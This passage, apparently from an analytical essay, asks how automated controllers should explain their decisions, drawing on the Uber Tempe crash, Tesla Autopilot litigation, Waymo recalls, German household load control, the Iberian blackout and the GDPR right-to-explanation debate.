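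No single action in the log explains the crash. An accurate explanation of the car's action 2.6 seconds before impact would be that it kept its speed because it had detected a stationary bicycle in the next lane. That looks sensible, since drivers pass stationary bicycles all the time. The explanation for 4.2 seconds before impact is much the same, with a vehicle in place of the bicycle. As with the overloaded transformer in the charging example, these explanations are true but don't reveal the fault. It becomes visible only when someone reads the whole sequence and notices that the software kept treating the same woman as a new object. To learn why, they need the policy, which includes the rule about discarding past positions.

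### What could have prevented the collision

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and did not brake for it, which looks like the easiest action to blame. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, before any emergency response because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but nothing alerted them that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

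The NTSB's figures make it possible to estimate what the pause cost. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. The software could decelerate by at most 7 m/s² and could increase its deceleration by at most 5 m/s² every second, so it needed 1.4 seconds just to reach full braking. If it had begun at once, its speed after t seconds would have been

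v = 19.3 − ½ × 5 × t².

At that rate, the car would have covered the 22 metres in about 1.23 seconds and hit the pedestrian at 15.5 metres per second, or about 35 mph, compared with the actual 39 mph. Removing the pause alone would therefore have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the pause removed and the new limit in place, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

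Changes that took effect earlier would have done more.

| Change | Estimated result | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator watching the road | Probably enough time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact | NTSB |
| Volvo's own emergency braking left on | No collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations; below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo |
| Uber's software of September 2018 | Braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact; no collision | Uber |

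The two simulations call for some caution because each company was testing its own product. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber tested software it had revised after the crash. The new version kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer paused before braking. Because Uber made these changes together, its simulation does not show how much each one contributed.

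Even so, going by the estimates, an attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or better software might each have prevented the crash alone, so it would be wrong to look for a single cause. A lawyer for any of the parties could truthfully say that, but for somebody else's failure, the woman would probably have lived.

### How far back the explanation goes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing causes were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The NTSB included the software's handling of the pedestrian in its findings, as a limitation whose risk Uber had failed to manage.

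Which of these causes an investigator finds depends on how far back they look. An investigator who looked only at the final 1.2 seconds would find the pause before braking. One who went back 5.6 seconds would also find the changing classifications, and one who went back to the start of the drive would also find the operator's behaviour. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the car's 39 minutes on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

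Explaining why a distracted person was the last safeguard requires going back several months. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person. The company could check on operators through an inward-facing camera but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that it had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.

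A safety case might have exposed the problem before the crash. Uber trained its operators to deal with people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met such people routinely. Because the software had no goal for these pedestrians, Uber would have had to argue that an operator would always step in. That would have been hard to defend after the company removed one of the two operators and seldom checked the other. Uber might still have missed the contradiction, but an outside assessor could have found it in the safety case.

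The NTSB's report is probably the best explanation a member of the public could hope for, but US law forbids parties from using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Injured people who sue therefore have to build a separate account of the accident from vehicle data, witnesses and experts. The rule fits the board's purpose, which is to prevent accidents without assigning blame.

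### A jury divides responsibility

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what a court may do with such an account. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, and the crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside an SUV parked on the shoulder.

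In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the award as $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence more than supported it.

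The jury divided one outcome between a person and a machine's maker, which the mathematical methods described earlier cannot do without a chosen baseline. Its figure of 33% is a judgement about responsibility that nobody could derive from the car's data alone. The families cannot learn from it what the software detected or why the car did not stop. A court can therefore compensate people for an episode without giving them a full explanation of the policy.

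The appeal is partly about the car's design. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the Chamber and other business groups urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it expands product liability law by creating a duty to adopt features that are not standard in cars. If the judges agree, plaintiffs in similar cases will find it harder to win by showing that a different design would have prevented the crash, even if they can explain the crash well.

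Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the judgment reversed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that, if the court doesn't reverse it, the states want the punitive award limited to three times the compensation. On the figures above, that limit would reduce the award from $200 million to about $128 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so this part of the dispute concerns Tesla's conduct more than the families' losses.

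### When a defect is a pattern of behaviour

Recalls are the clearest examples of regulators accepting an explanation of a driving policy. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has recalled software because of how the software prioritized competing aims.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The crash-reporting order did not cover these incidents because the cars had not hit anyone. In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) told Waymo that the investigation concerned the system's performance around school buses and its ability to follow the relevant laws. The agency was also looking for similar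 incidents.

Waymo announced a recall a week later. Its account, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is a good example of how to explain a learned or partly learned policy to outsiders. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. When a car had stopped for a school bus, this software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road while children were still getting on or off.

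The explanation passes the difference test that the charging operator's first answer failed. The preference for keeping out of the way existed before August, so it could not by itself explain why the cars began passing buses when they did, but the new predictions could. Those predictions would have done no harm if the software had ranked waiting for a school bus above clearing its path. Waymo updated the software so that avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

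Waymo reported that all 3,067 cars in the recall had the defect, because they all ran the same software. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The first event it identified was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then went past. Waymo attributed this event to the defect only later, after its engineers noticed a rise in such events and looked for a common cause. Seen alone, the September event could have been a sensor error or a misjudged gap.

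Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the company had updated them all in mid-November, which suggests that the ranking was not the whole explanation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

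The original explanation could still be correct, because some of the later incidents may have had other causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them, but was published while the board was still investigating the cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

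On a bus camera, the September and January incidents would have looked much the same, with a Waymo car slowing or stopping and then moving off too early. Waymo attributed the September behaviour to the software's priorities. In January, the car had requested help from a person and moved off after receiving a wrong answer. If that answer caused the car to move, changing the software's priorities would not have prevented the error, but a rule requiring the car to wait whenever its own sensors detected an extended stop arm might have. An explanation of an automated vehicle's policy is therefore incomplete if it omits the people who advise the vehicle and how the software uses their advice.

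NHTSA has treated other driving behaviour in the same way. In July 2026 its head told driverless car companies to fix what he called a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In May 2026, Waymo recalled software because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes that defect only by how the cars behave, without tying it to a particular accident.

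Waymo's explanation for its recall over motorway roadworks is less satisfactory. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, because a car with the first recognises the construction zone but enters it anyway.

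The repair addresses both possible faults. Waymo improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that enters one. This was a sensible safety measure because Waymo could protect road workers without first establishing which fault had caused which event. But if the cars start entering construction zones again, investigators will have to separate the two faults to tell which part of the repair failed. NHTSA could make that easier by requiring companies to state, for each event behind a recall, what the car had detected and which of its priorities determined what it did.

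## Electricity grids: what operators must record and explain

Much of the automatic control in electricity grids follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. A protection relay disconnects a power plant when the voltage passes a set limit, and load-shedding schemes cut off customers when the frequency falls too far. People still do a lot of the switching. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage control on the morning of the 28 April 2025 blackout.

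Grid operators also use software for planning and advice. Spain's transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, calculates every day which plants have to run to keep the network within its technical limits. According to EPRI, control rooms typically have tools that check every five or ten minutes whether the grid could survive a fault.

It is unclear how widely learned controllers are used on live grids in 2026. None of the main causes investigators identified for the Iberian blackout involves one. Public information about control-room software can be limited, and EPRI notes that the reports on the blackout do not document which tools the Spanish control room had. The duties to record and explain grid control therefore apply mostly to hand-written rules and human operators, but the German rules on car chargers do not exempt learned controllers.

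### Interventions against plants and households

When a power line is about to overload, network operators order plants on one side of the bottleneck to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more. This is called redispatch. The German government told the Bundestag that managing such bottlenecks had cost about €3.1 billion the previous year, and that the national regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, publishes the data online.

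Article 13 of the EU's Electricity Regulation (2019/943) requires grid operators to use objective criteria for redispatch and to report on it. The criteria apply to the operator's policy, meaning how it chooses between plants. A national total shows how much bottlenecks cost, but a wind farm's owner can't learn from it why the operator turned down that farm and not the one next to it.

Households face similar intervention under section 14a of Germany's Energy Industry Act. It covers private car chargers, heat pumps, air conditioning and batteries that draw more than 4.2 kW, generally if they came into service after 2023. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Beschluss BK6-22-300* (2023) explains that network operators might otherwise refuse new chargers and heat pumps for fear of overloads, and that some had already begun to. Households pay lower network charges in return for accepting control.

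The Bundesnetzagentur's *Festlegung zur Durchführung der netzorientierten Steuerung von steuerbaren Verbrauchseinrichtungen* (2023) sets out the detailed rules. Each reduction must be suitable and objectively necessary, and the operator must establish the need from current measurements of the local network. The operator must also draw on all participating devices in the area without discrimination and assume that reducing any device's power relieves the network equally.

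The controller that limited home A for three hours and left home B alone may have breached the non-discrimination rule. Its operator could not argue that limiting home A helped the transformer more, but it could argue that the order of plugging in is a neutral criterion, since the rules do not expressly require neighbours to take turns. If that criterion leads to the same household being limited every evening, however, the operator would struggle to show that it draws on all the devices in the area.

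### What a household can learn

Home A's owner cannot use the AI Act's right to an explanation because it excludes safety components in electricity supply. The owner can use the GDPR's right only if the cuts count as a significant decision. The section 14a rules have neither restriction, but households get much less information under them than the regulator does.

| Information | What it covers | Who gets it |
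|---|---|---|
| Notice that a reduction is under way | Action | Household, if it has set up a way to receive it |
| Measurements behind an intervention, devices affected, size and duration | Actions | Bundesnetzagentur, on request |
| Number of devices, duration and average reduction | All interventions in one area in a month | Public |
| Plans to reduce future interventions | The network | Public |

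The network operator must document its interventions clearly enough for an expert outsider to follow them, and keep the records for at least two years. The AI Act's usual minimum for logs is six months. If a household asks in June about the previous November, the records should therefore still exist. But under these rules only the Bundesnetzagentur can demand them, so the household would have to use the GDPR to get the entries about it. The household must also be able to prove that its charger obeyed the command, and the operator can demand that proof if it has legitimate doubts.

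Even the regulator receives mainly a record of what happened. The operator must document which devices it limited and the measurements that made a reduction necessary, but the list of required contents does not include the reason for choosing one device over another. The documents could therefore prove that the transformer was overloaded without explaining that choice.

The public figures can't answer that question either. BDEW's *Empfehlungen für das Format von Veröffentlichungspflichten nach § 14a EnWG* (2025), a recommendation by the German energy industry association, defines the duration as the number of hours in which the operator limited any device in the area. It defines the intensity for one day as

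(installed power − permitted power) / installed power × hours of intervention / 24,

and averages this over the month. Suppose that the overload lasts from 18:00 to 21:00 on all 30 evenings of a month. The two chargers have 22 kW of installed power between them, and the operator permits 15.2 kW. The daily intensity is 6.8/22 × 3/24, or about 3.9%. If the controller limits A on 29 evenings and B on one, the public entry shows two devices, 90 hours and 3.9%. If the homes take turns every five minutes, the entry is exactly the same.

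A's owner can learn from the entry that the area has a problem, whether the operator plans to expand or optimise the network, and the expected completion date to the nearest half-year.

The household has to release the network operator from liability for damage caused by a reduction that complied with the rules, except in some cases of serious fault or personal injury. If A's owner pays for public charging before every night shift, they would probably need evidence of a breach, such as discrimination between A and B, to recover the cost.

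Operators that do not yet have the necessary measurements can use a simpler policy until the end of 2028. They may limit devices preventively for up to two hours a day, for no more than 24 months in any area, and must notify the household in writing before the first time. An operator that uses a fixed timetable can explain the policy by printing the timetable. However, because the operator acts on planning data rather than current conditions on the local network, it may limit devices on evenings when the network does not need relief.

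A household may also have controllers of its own. If an energy management system coordinates a charger and a small heat pump, the network operator must allow them at least

4.2 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 7.56 kW

together, and the household can divide this as it likes. If its software gives the heat pump 5 kW, the car gets 2.56 kW. The network operator can explain the limit of 7.56 kW, but only the supplier of the home software can explain why the car got so little of it. VDE FNN's *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung*, from a German technical forum for network operators, points out that control measures under several laws, sometimes with different responsible parties, can affect the same property.

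### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The EU's guideline on operating transmission systems, Regulation 2017/1485, requires an investigation after an incident of this size. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up an expert panel under Article 15(5) on 12 May 2025, as described in its *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The panel had to publish its root-cause analysis, so the public received an explanation without having to request one.

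The panel had 49 members from network operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Its two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian operators that the blackout had not affected, but the panel also included experts from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC. It published a factual report in October 2025 and its final report on 20 March 2026.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets out the final report's sequence of events. In the half-hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage.

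| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by another 208 MW; voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
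| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. The collapse began with voltage that was too high. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop it, because its designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency.

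The rules for classifying incidents had a similar gap. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal*, a post on the legal blog gruizlegal (2026), reprints the relevant part of the report. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, but a violation has to last more than 30 seconds to count. The earlier oscillations did not count either. If the grid had survived, the voltage rise would not have counted under these criteria, even though it had nearly caused a blackout.

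### Settings that made the voltage rise

Grid operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Spanish rules had most renewable plants absorb it in fixed proportion to the useful power they produced:

Q = kP,

where P is the useful power, Q is the reactive power absorbed and k is a constant. With k = 0.2, a solar farm producing 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts production to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12, and the voltage rises. Voltage does not appear in the formula, so the farm does nothing to counteract the rise.

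The same effect is stronger when a plant disconnects, because it stops absorbing reactive power altogether. The higher voltage can then push the next plant over its limit. Any one disconnection might be explained by saying that the voltage was too high for that plant. This is true, and the relay may have worked perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the voltage kept rising.

The panel attributed the disconnections to plants' protection settings and to voltage rules. ENTSO-E's slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give Spain's upper voltage limit as 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Power Magazine reports that Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left at most 5 kV between the network's permitted maximum and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Some plants were set to disconnect below the required levels, and some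 disconnected immediately, without a delay to let a brief spike pass.

Conventional plants also provided less voltage support than the grid needed. Several large generators reached the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond to a change in voltage, and a plant that fell short faced no financial consequence.

Red Eléctrica manually controlled its shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Staff had disconnected some during the oscillations because the voltage was too low. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to switch on the rest. Disconnecting reactors is a sensible response to low voltage, but it became dangerous because the voltage could rise faster than staff could reconnect them.

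The panel tested parts of this account with simulations. They showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, which makes a grid's frequency change more slowly, would not have kept Spain in step with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* cites the second result against the popular explanation that too little inertia caused the blackout. The simulations are whole-trajectory counterfactuals, like rerunning home A's evening from 18:00.

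### An episode without a single policy

The mathematics used for one controller needs an addition here. The next state of a grid depends on what all N controllers do at once, so its probability is

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a¹ₜ, a²ₜ, …, aᴺₜ).

Each controller has its own policy and observes only part of the grid's state. Nobody designed the combination of these policies, which could be called the grid's policy, and in Spain nobody knew all of it.

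An invented example shows why this makes it hard to say how much each cause contributed. Three solar farms are set to disconnect when the voltage reaches 436, 438 and 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kV. A disturbance lifts the voltage to 436 kV. The first farm disconnects, which raises the voltage to 439 kV. The second then disconnects, raising it to 442 kV, and the third follows, raising it to 445 kV.

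| Change to one farm | Farms that disconnect | Disconnections avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| First farm waits until 437 kV | 0 | 3 |
| Second farm waits until 440 kV | 1 | 2 |
| Third farm waits until 443 kV | 2 | 1 |

The avoided disconnections add up to six, although only three happened. The same double counting arose with home A's cuts, but here three companies made the choices, and each can point out that the others' settings mattered too. If the law requires farms to stay connected only up to 435 kV, none of the companies has broken it. A regulator could prevent the whole cascade by raising that limit, so the rule is as much a cause as any farm's setting.

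The panel's non-binding recommendations follow this logic, since each would change a policy or rule that governs many future actions. The panel wants plants to respond to voltage instead of keeping a fixed ratio, reactors to be switched automatically, protection settings to be checked, and Spain to adopt the lower European voltage limit of 420 kV.

### Missing records

The investigators of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona could work from one car's detailed log, but the panel investigating the blackout in Spain and Portugal needed data from many companies. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that missing fault records prevented it from finding out why some plants had disconnected before the blackout. The owners all said they had no records to supply.

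The panel also could not establish the exact order of many events, because they happened so close together and the clocks were poorly synchronised. Its list may omit some disconnections. Investigators need the order to tell causes from effects in a cascade. If the clocks in the invented example were wrong by a second, an investigator might conclude that the third farm had started the cascade.

Small rooftop solar systems were harder still to observe. According to pv magazine, two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered combined data. They showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose, but figures from two companies are only an indication of what happened across the country.

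The panel also had trouble getting data that did exist. Network operators in Portugal and France delivered theirs on time, but collecting data from other companies in Spain "proved more challenging", according to the report's summary, quoted in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). The panel recommends a permanent system for sharing data, so that investigators do not have to negotiate access after each incident. It also wants companies to practise delivering standardised evidence within 24 hours of a major event. Both measures would help only if plants record their faults.

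### Who disputes the result

The panel attributed the causes to the operator, the plants and the rules, but did not say how much each contributed. It said national authorities should decide liability. Those involved have been more willing to assign blame.

Red Eléctrica (2025) wrote in its June report that its daily planning always assumed that plants would meet their legal obligations. The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the president of their association, Aelec, said that Red Eléctrica had ignored repeated warnings and had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation (large rotating machines that can help control voltage). EPRI, in its review for Iberdrola and Endesa, likewise observed that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled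 was the lowest recorded in 2025, and that nobody had replaced a unit declared unavailable the night before.

An official Spanish inquiry blamed the blackout on both errors at conventional plants and "bad planning" by the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The two criticisms are compatible, but each side has chosen a reference policy under which the other's conduct needs explaining. Red Eléctrica takes its own schedule as given and asks what the plants should have done, while the utilities take the plants' performance as given and ask who should have scheduled more of them.

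The regulator, the CNMC, is also part of the dispute. It took years to approve a new voltage-control procedure. In September 2026 Spain's secretary of state for energy attributed the delay to companies that might not have wanted the procedure approved, according to *El Gobierno atribuye el retraso de la CNMC en la norma clave* (Vélez, 2026). The CNMC also had three experts on the panel and is now deciding whom to fine. This is a good reason to have investigators with no stake in the rules they are examining, though it doesn't show that the panel got the engineering wrong.

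The CNMC expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). By early December 2026 it had calculated its first proposed fines, which were for minor infringements and could not exceed €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) counts three cases of very serious infringements, including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

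Separate cases suit the question of whether a company broke a rule, because its own settings and records can often answer it. They are a poor way to explain the blackout, because a company could contribute to it without breaking any rule. For example, a solar farm that reduced its output at 12:32 and absorbed less reactive power in exact proportion helped to push up the voltage, but it was doing what Spanish rules required.

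## Arguments for the action, the episode and the policy as the unit

The experts who examined the Iberian blackout explained it as a single episode, whereas the Spanish regulator is judging each company's conduct separately. Trading supervisors ask firms about their strategies, and the Platform Work Directive lets an Uber driver ask about one fare. These units suit different tasks, but the GDPR refers only to "a decision", which leaves the unit unclear when a controller acts in sequence. Legal scholars have debated a related question since 2016, mostly in the context of loans.

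### The dispute over a right to explanation

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) began the debate with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*. They told computer scientists that the GDPR would let people demand explanations of algorithmic decisions and could force a complete overhaul of widely used techniques. The paper's first version relied on Recital 71, which mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" but is not binding.

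Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in response, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), that the regulation gave people much less. They distinguished an account of how a system generally works from the reasons for a specific decision. An organisation can normally give only the general account before a decision, but could give both afterwards. In their view, the GDPR required only the general account, which they called a "right to be informed". They also pointed out that an earlier draft had included a right to have specific decisions explained, and that legislators seemed to have left it out on purpose. Wachter and Mittelstadt later proposed a kind of explanation that reveals nothing of a system's inner workings, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017).

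Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, rejected the separation between explaining a model and explaining a single decision. A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete account of the model, combined with a person's data, also explains the decision about that person. They preferred to judge an explanation by what it enables people to do, which at a minimum should include working out whether they have a discrimination claim.

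The CJEU's 2025 ruling on CK's phone contract went against the narrow reading, since it required an explanation of her own result. AlgoSoc (2024) had already noted that the Advocate General defined "meaningful" much as Selbst and Powles did. But neither side treated the episode as a unit to be explained, because a credit model scores an applicant only once.

Other scholars doubted that explanations were the right remedy. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right that looks useful but changes little. Few people use their existing rights to request data, and bias may be visible only across all of a system's users. When software makes choices in real time, an explanation given long afterwards comes too late to help. Edwards and Veale wanted more work on improving systems before they are used, for example through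 impact assessments.

Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, offers a way to reconcile these views by arguing that the GDPR does include a right to explanation, but that the dispute over individual decisions had obscured a wider set of rules for holding organisations to account. According to Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, she sees several layers of transparency in the regulation, with the individual layer tied to people's rights to contest decisions and to correct or erase data. This answers the complaint that individual explanations cannot do everything, because on her reading the regulation does not rely on them alone.

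Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have good reason to want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems. This problem is most serious for controllers that run on neural networks.

### Explaining each action

A lawyer who wants every action explained could argue as follows.

1. The law attaches the duty to explain to a decision about a person.
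2. Each output of a controller is such a decision, because it selects one outcome over others and takes effect without human review.
3. Each output can be wrong for reasons of its own, so explaining one does not explain the rest.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which outputs will turn out to matter.
5. The operator must therefore be ready to explain any of them.

The third premise is the most persuasive. Suppose a faulty meter showed an overload at 19:35 when there was none, and the system made a cut in response. A description of the policy would still be true, and a summary of the evening might omit the meter. Only someone who examined that one cut would find the mistake.

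Some laws also require reasons for the individual case. A US rule on refused credit, quoted in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024), requires lenders to give specific reasons. A lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or that it followed its internal standards. Edwards and Veale describe a French law that requires public bodies to disclose, on request, an algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting, as applied to the person's situation.

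An obvious objection to using the single action as the unit is that most of a controller's outputs have no significant effect alone, so they fall short of the threshold in Article 22. A defender can reply that the operator only has to be ready to explain each output, and that people will ask about the ones that matter to them. This reply works for a broker's forced sale of a customer's holdings, but not for home A, where no single cut is significant enough to meet the threshold. Even if a court added the cuts together, the owner would get 36 separate explanations after asking about one evening.

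Another objection is that the reasons for an action often lie in earlier steps, as they did for the cut at 19:35. Someone defending the action as the unit could include those steps among the reasons, but the operator would then in effect be explaining an episode. The argument for explaining actions is therefore sound when one output causes the harm, or when something went wrong in that output alone, but weak when the harm comes from how the outputs are linked.

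### Explaining the episode

The case for the episode starts from the purpose of the law.

1. The law requires explanations so that people can respond to what has happened to them.
2. What a sequential controller does to someone is often the work of many linked actions, none of which would have done it alone.
3. A set of separately explained actions leaves out how one led to the next, and a description of the policy leaves out the events that produced this result.
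4. To serve its purpose, an explanation must therefore cover the course of events.

Some evidence suggests that lawyers think about explanations in this practical way. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision, then analysed nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts' views on whether an explanation complied with the GDPR were closely connected to whether it let people exercise their rights. The study supports the premise about purpose, though its sample was small, and it provides no evidence about episodes because the case had only one step.

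*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that a chatbot's effects on a user are "not reducible to one-off interactions", because nobody can meaningfully isolate one reply from a long exchange. Similarly, investigators could see the fault in the Uber car in Tempe only when they read the whole sequence.

A lawyer could object that the GDPR uses the word "decision", not "episode". Someone defending the episode as the unit could cite the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's reference to "successive decisions", though that is only one national court. The more serious problem is that whoever chooses where an episode starts and ends can shape the explanation.

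### Where an episode begins and ends

Suppose both cars in the charging example are fully charged by morning, and over a month the controller limits A on 29 evenings and B on one. The operator could then truthfully give any of these answers.

| Period explained | What the operator can truthfully write |
|---|---|
| 19:35 to 19:40 | A lost 0.57 kWh because it was already on reduced power. |
| 18:00 to 21:00 | A lost 20.4 kWh because it had plugged in first. |
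| 18:00 to 07:00 | Both cars were full by morning. |
| The whole month | The controller limited A on 29 evenings and B on one. |

The person asking for an explanation has a better claim than the operator to choose the period it covers, because an operator that wanted to avoid trouble would choose the five minutes or the whole night. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, compare the problem to a security camera outside a bank. The camera records hundreds of hours of video, but an investigator may need only the three seconds in which a suspect walks past. Which seconds matter depends on the purpose of the investigation, and nobody can build that into the camera in advance.

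But claimants can also pick a misleading period. Suppose the controller tossed a fair coin each evening to decide which home to limit. The chance of choosing home A on five particular evenings in a row is 1 in 32, but the chance of at least one such run over 100 evenings is about 81%. A's owner could make this fair policy look biased by asking only about the five evenings in such a run.

A better approach is to let the person choose the outcome they want explained and have a rule set where the episode starts and ends. The episode could start at the last moment when the controller's choice was not influenced by the results of its own earlier actions. Here the explanation should start at 18:00, when the state contains only the overload and the order of plugging in, because by 18:05 the state includes A's reduced power, which the controller caused. The episode could end when the outcome matters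 to the person, which for a car charger is when the owner next needs the car.

Some controllers never have such a clear starting point. A market maker's holdings at three in the afternoon are the result of all its earlier trades. If a trade's influence halves every hour, about 3% (1/32) of it remains after five hours, so an account of the last five hours might be enough. Regulators would have to decide how much influence an account may leave out, because a firm could otherwise choose a conveniently short period. They could also require the firm to state whether its conclusion would change if the episode started an hour earlier or ended an hour later.

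### Explaining the policy

Explaining the policy looks much more economical.

1. A controller's policy and the situation it is in together determine each action, or at least its probability.
2. Anyone who understands the policy can therefore work out why the controller acted as it did in a given situation.
3. The policy is also what people designed and can change, whereas actions and episodes only result from it.
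4. One explanation of the policy can therefore replace countless explanations of actions and episodes, and it also covers people who never ask.

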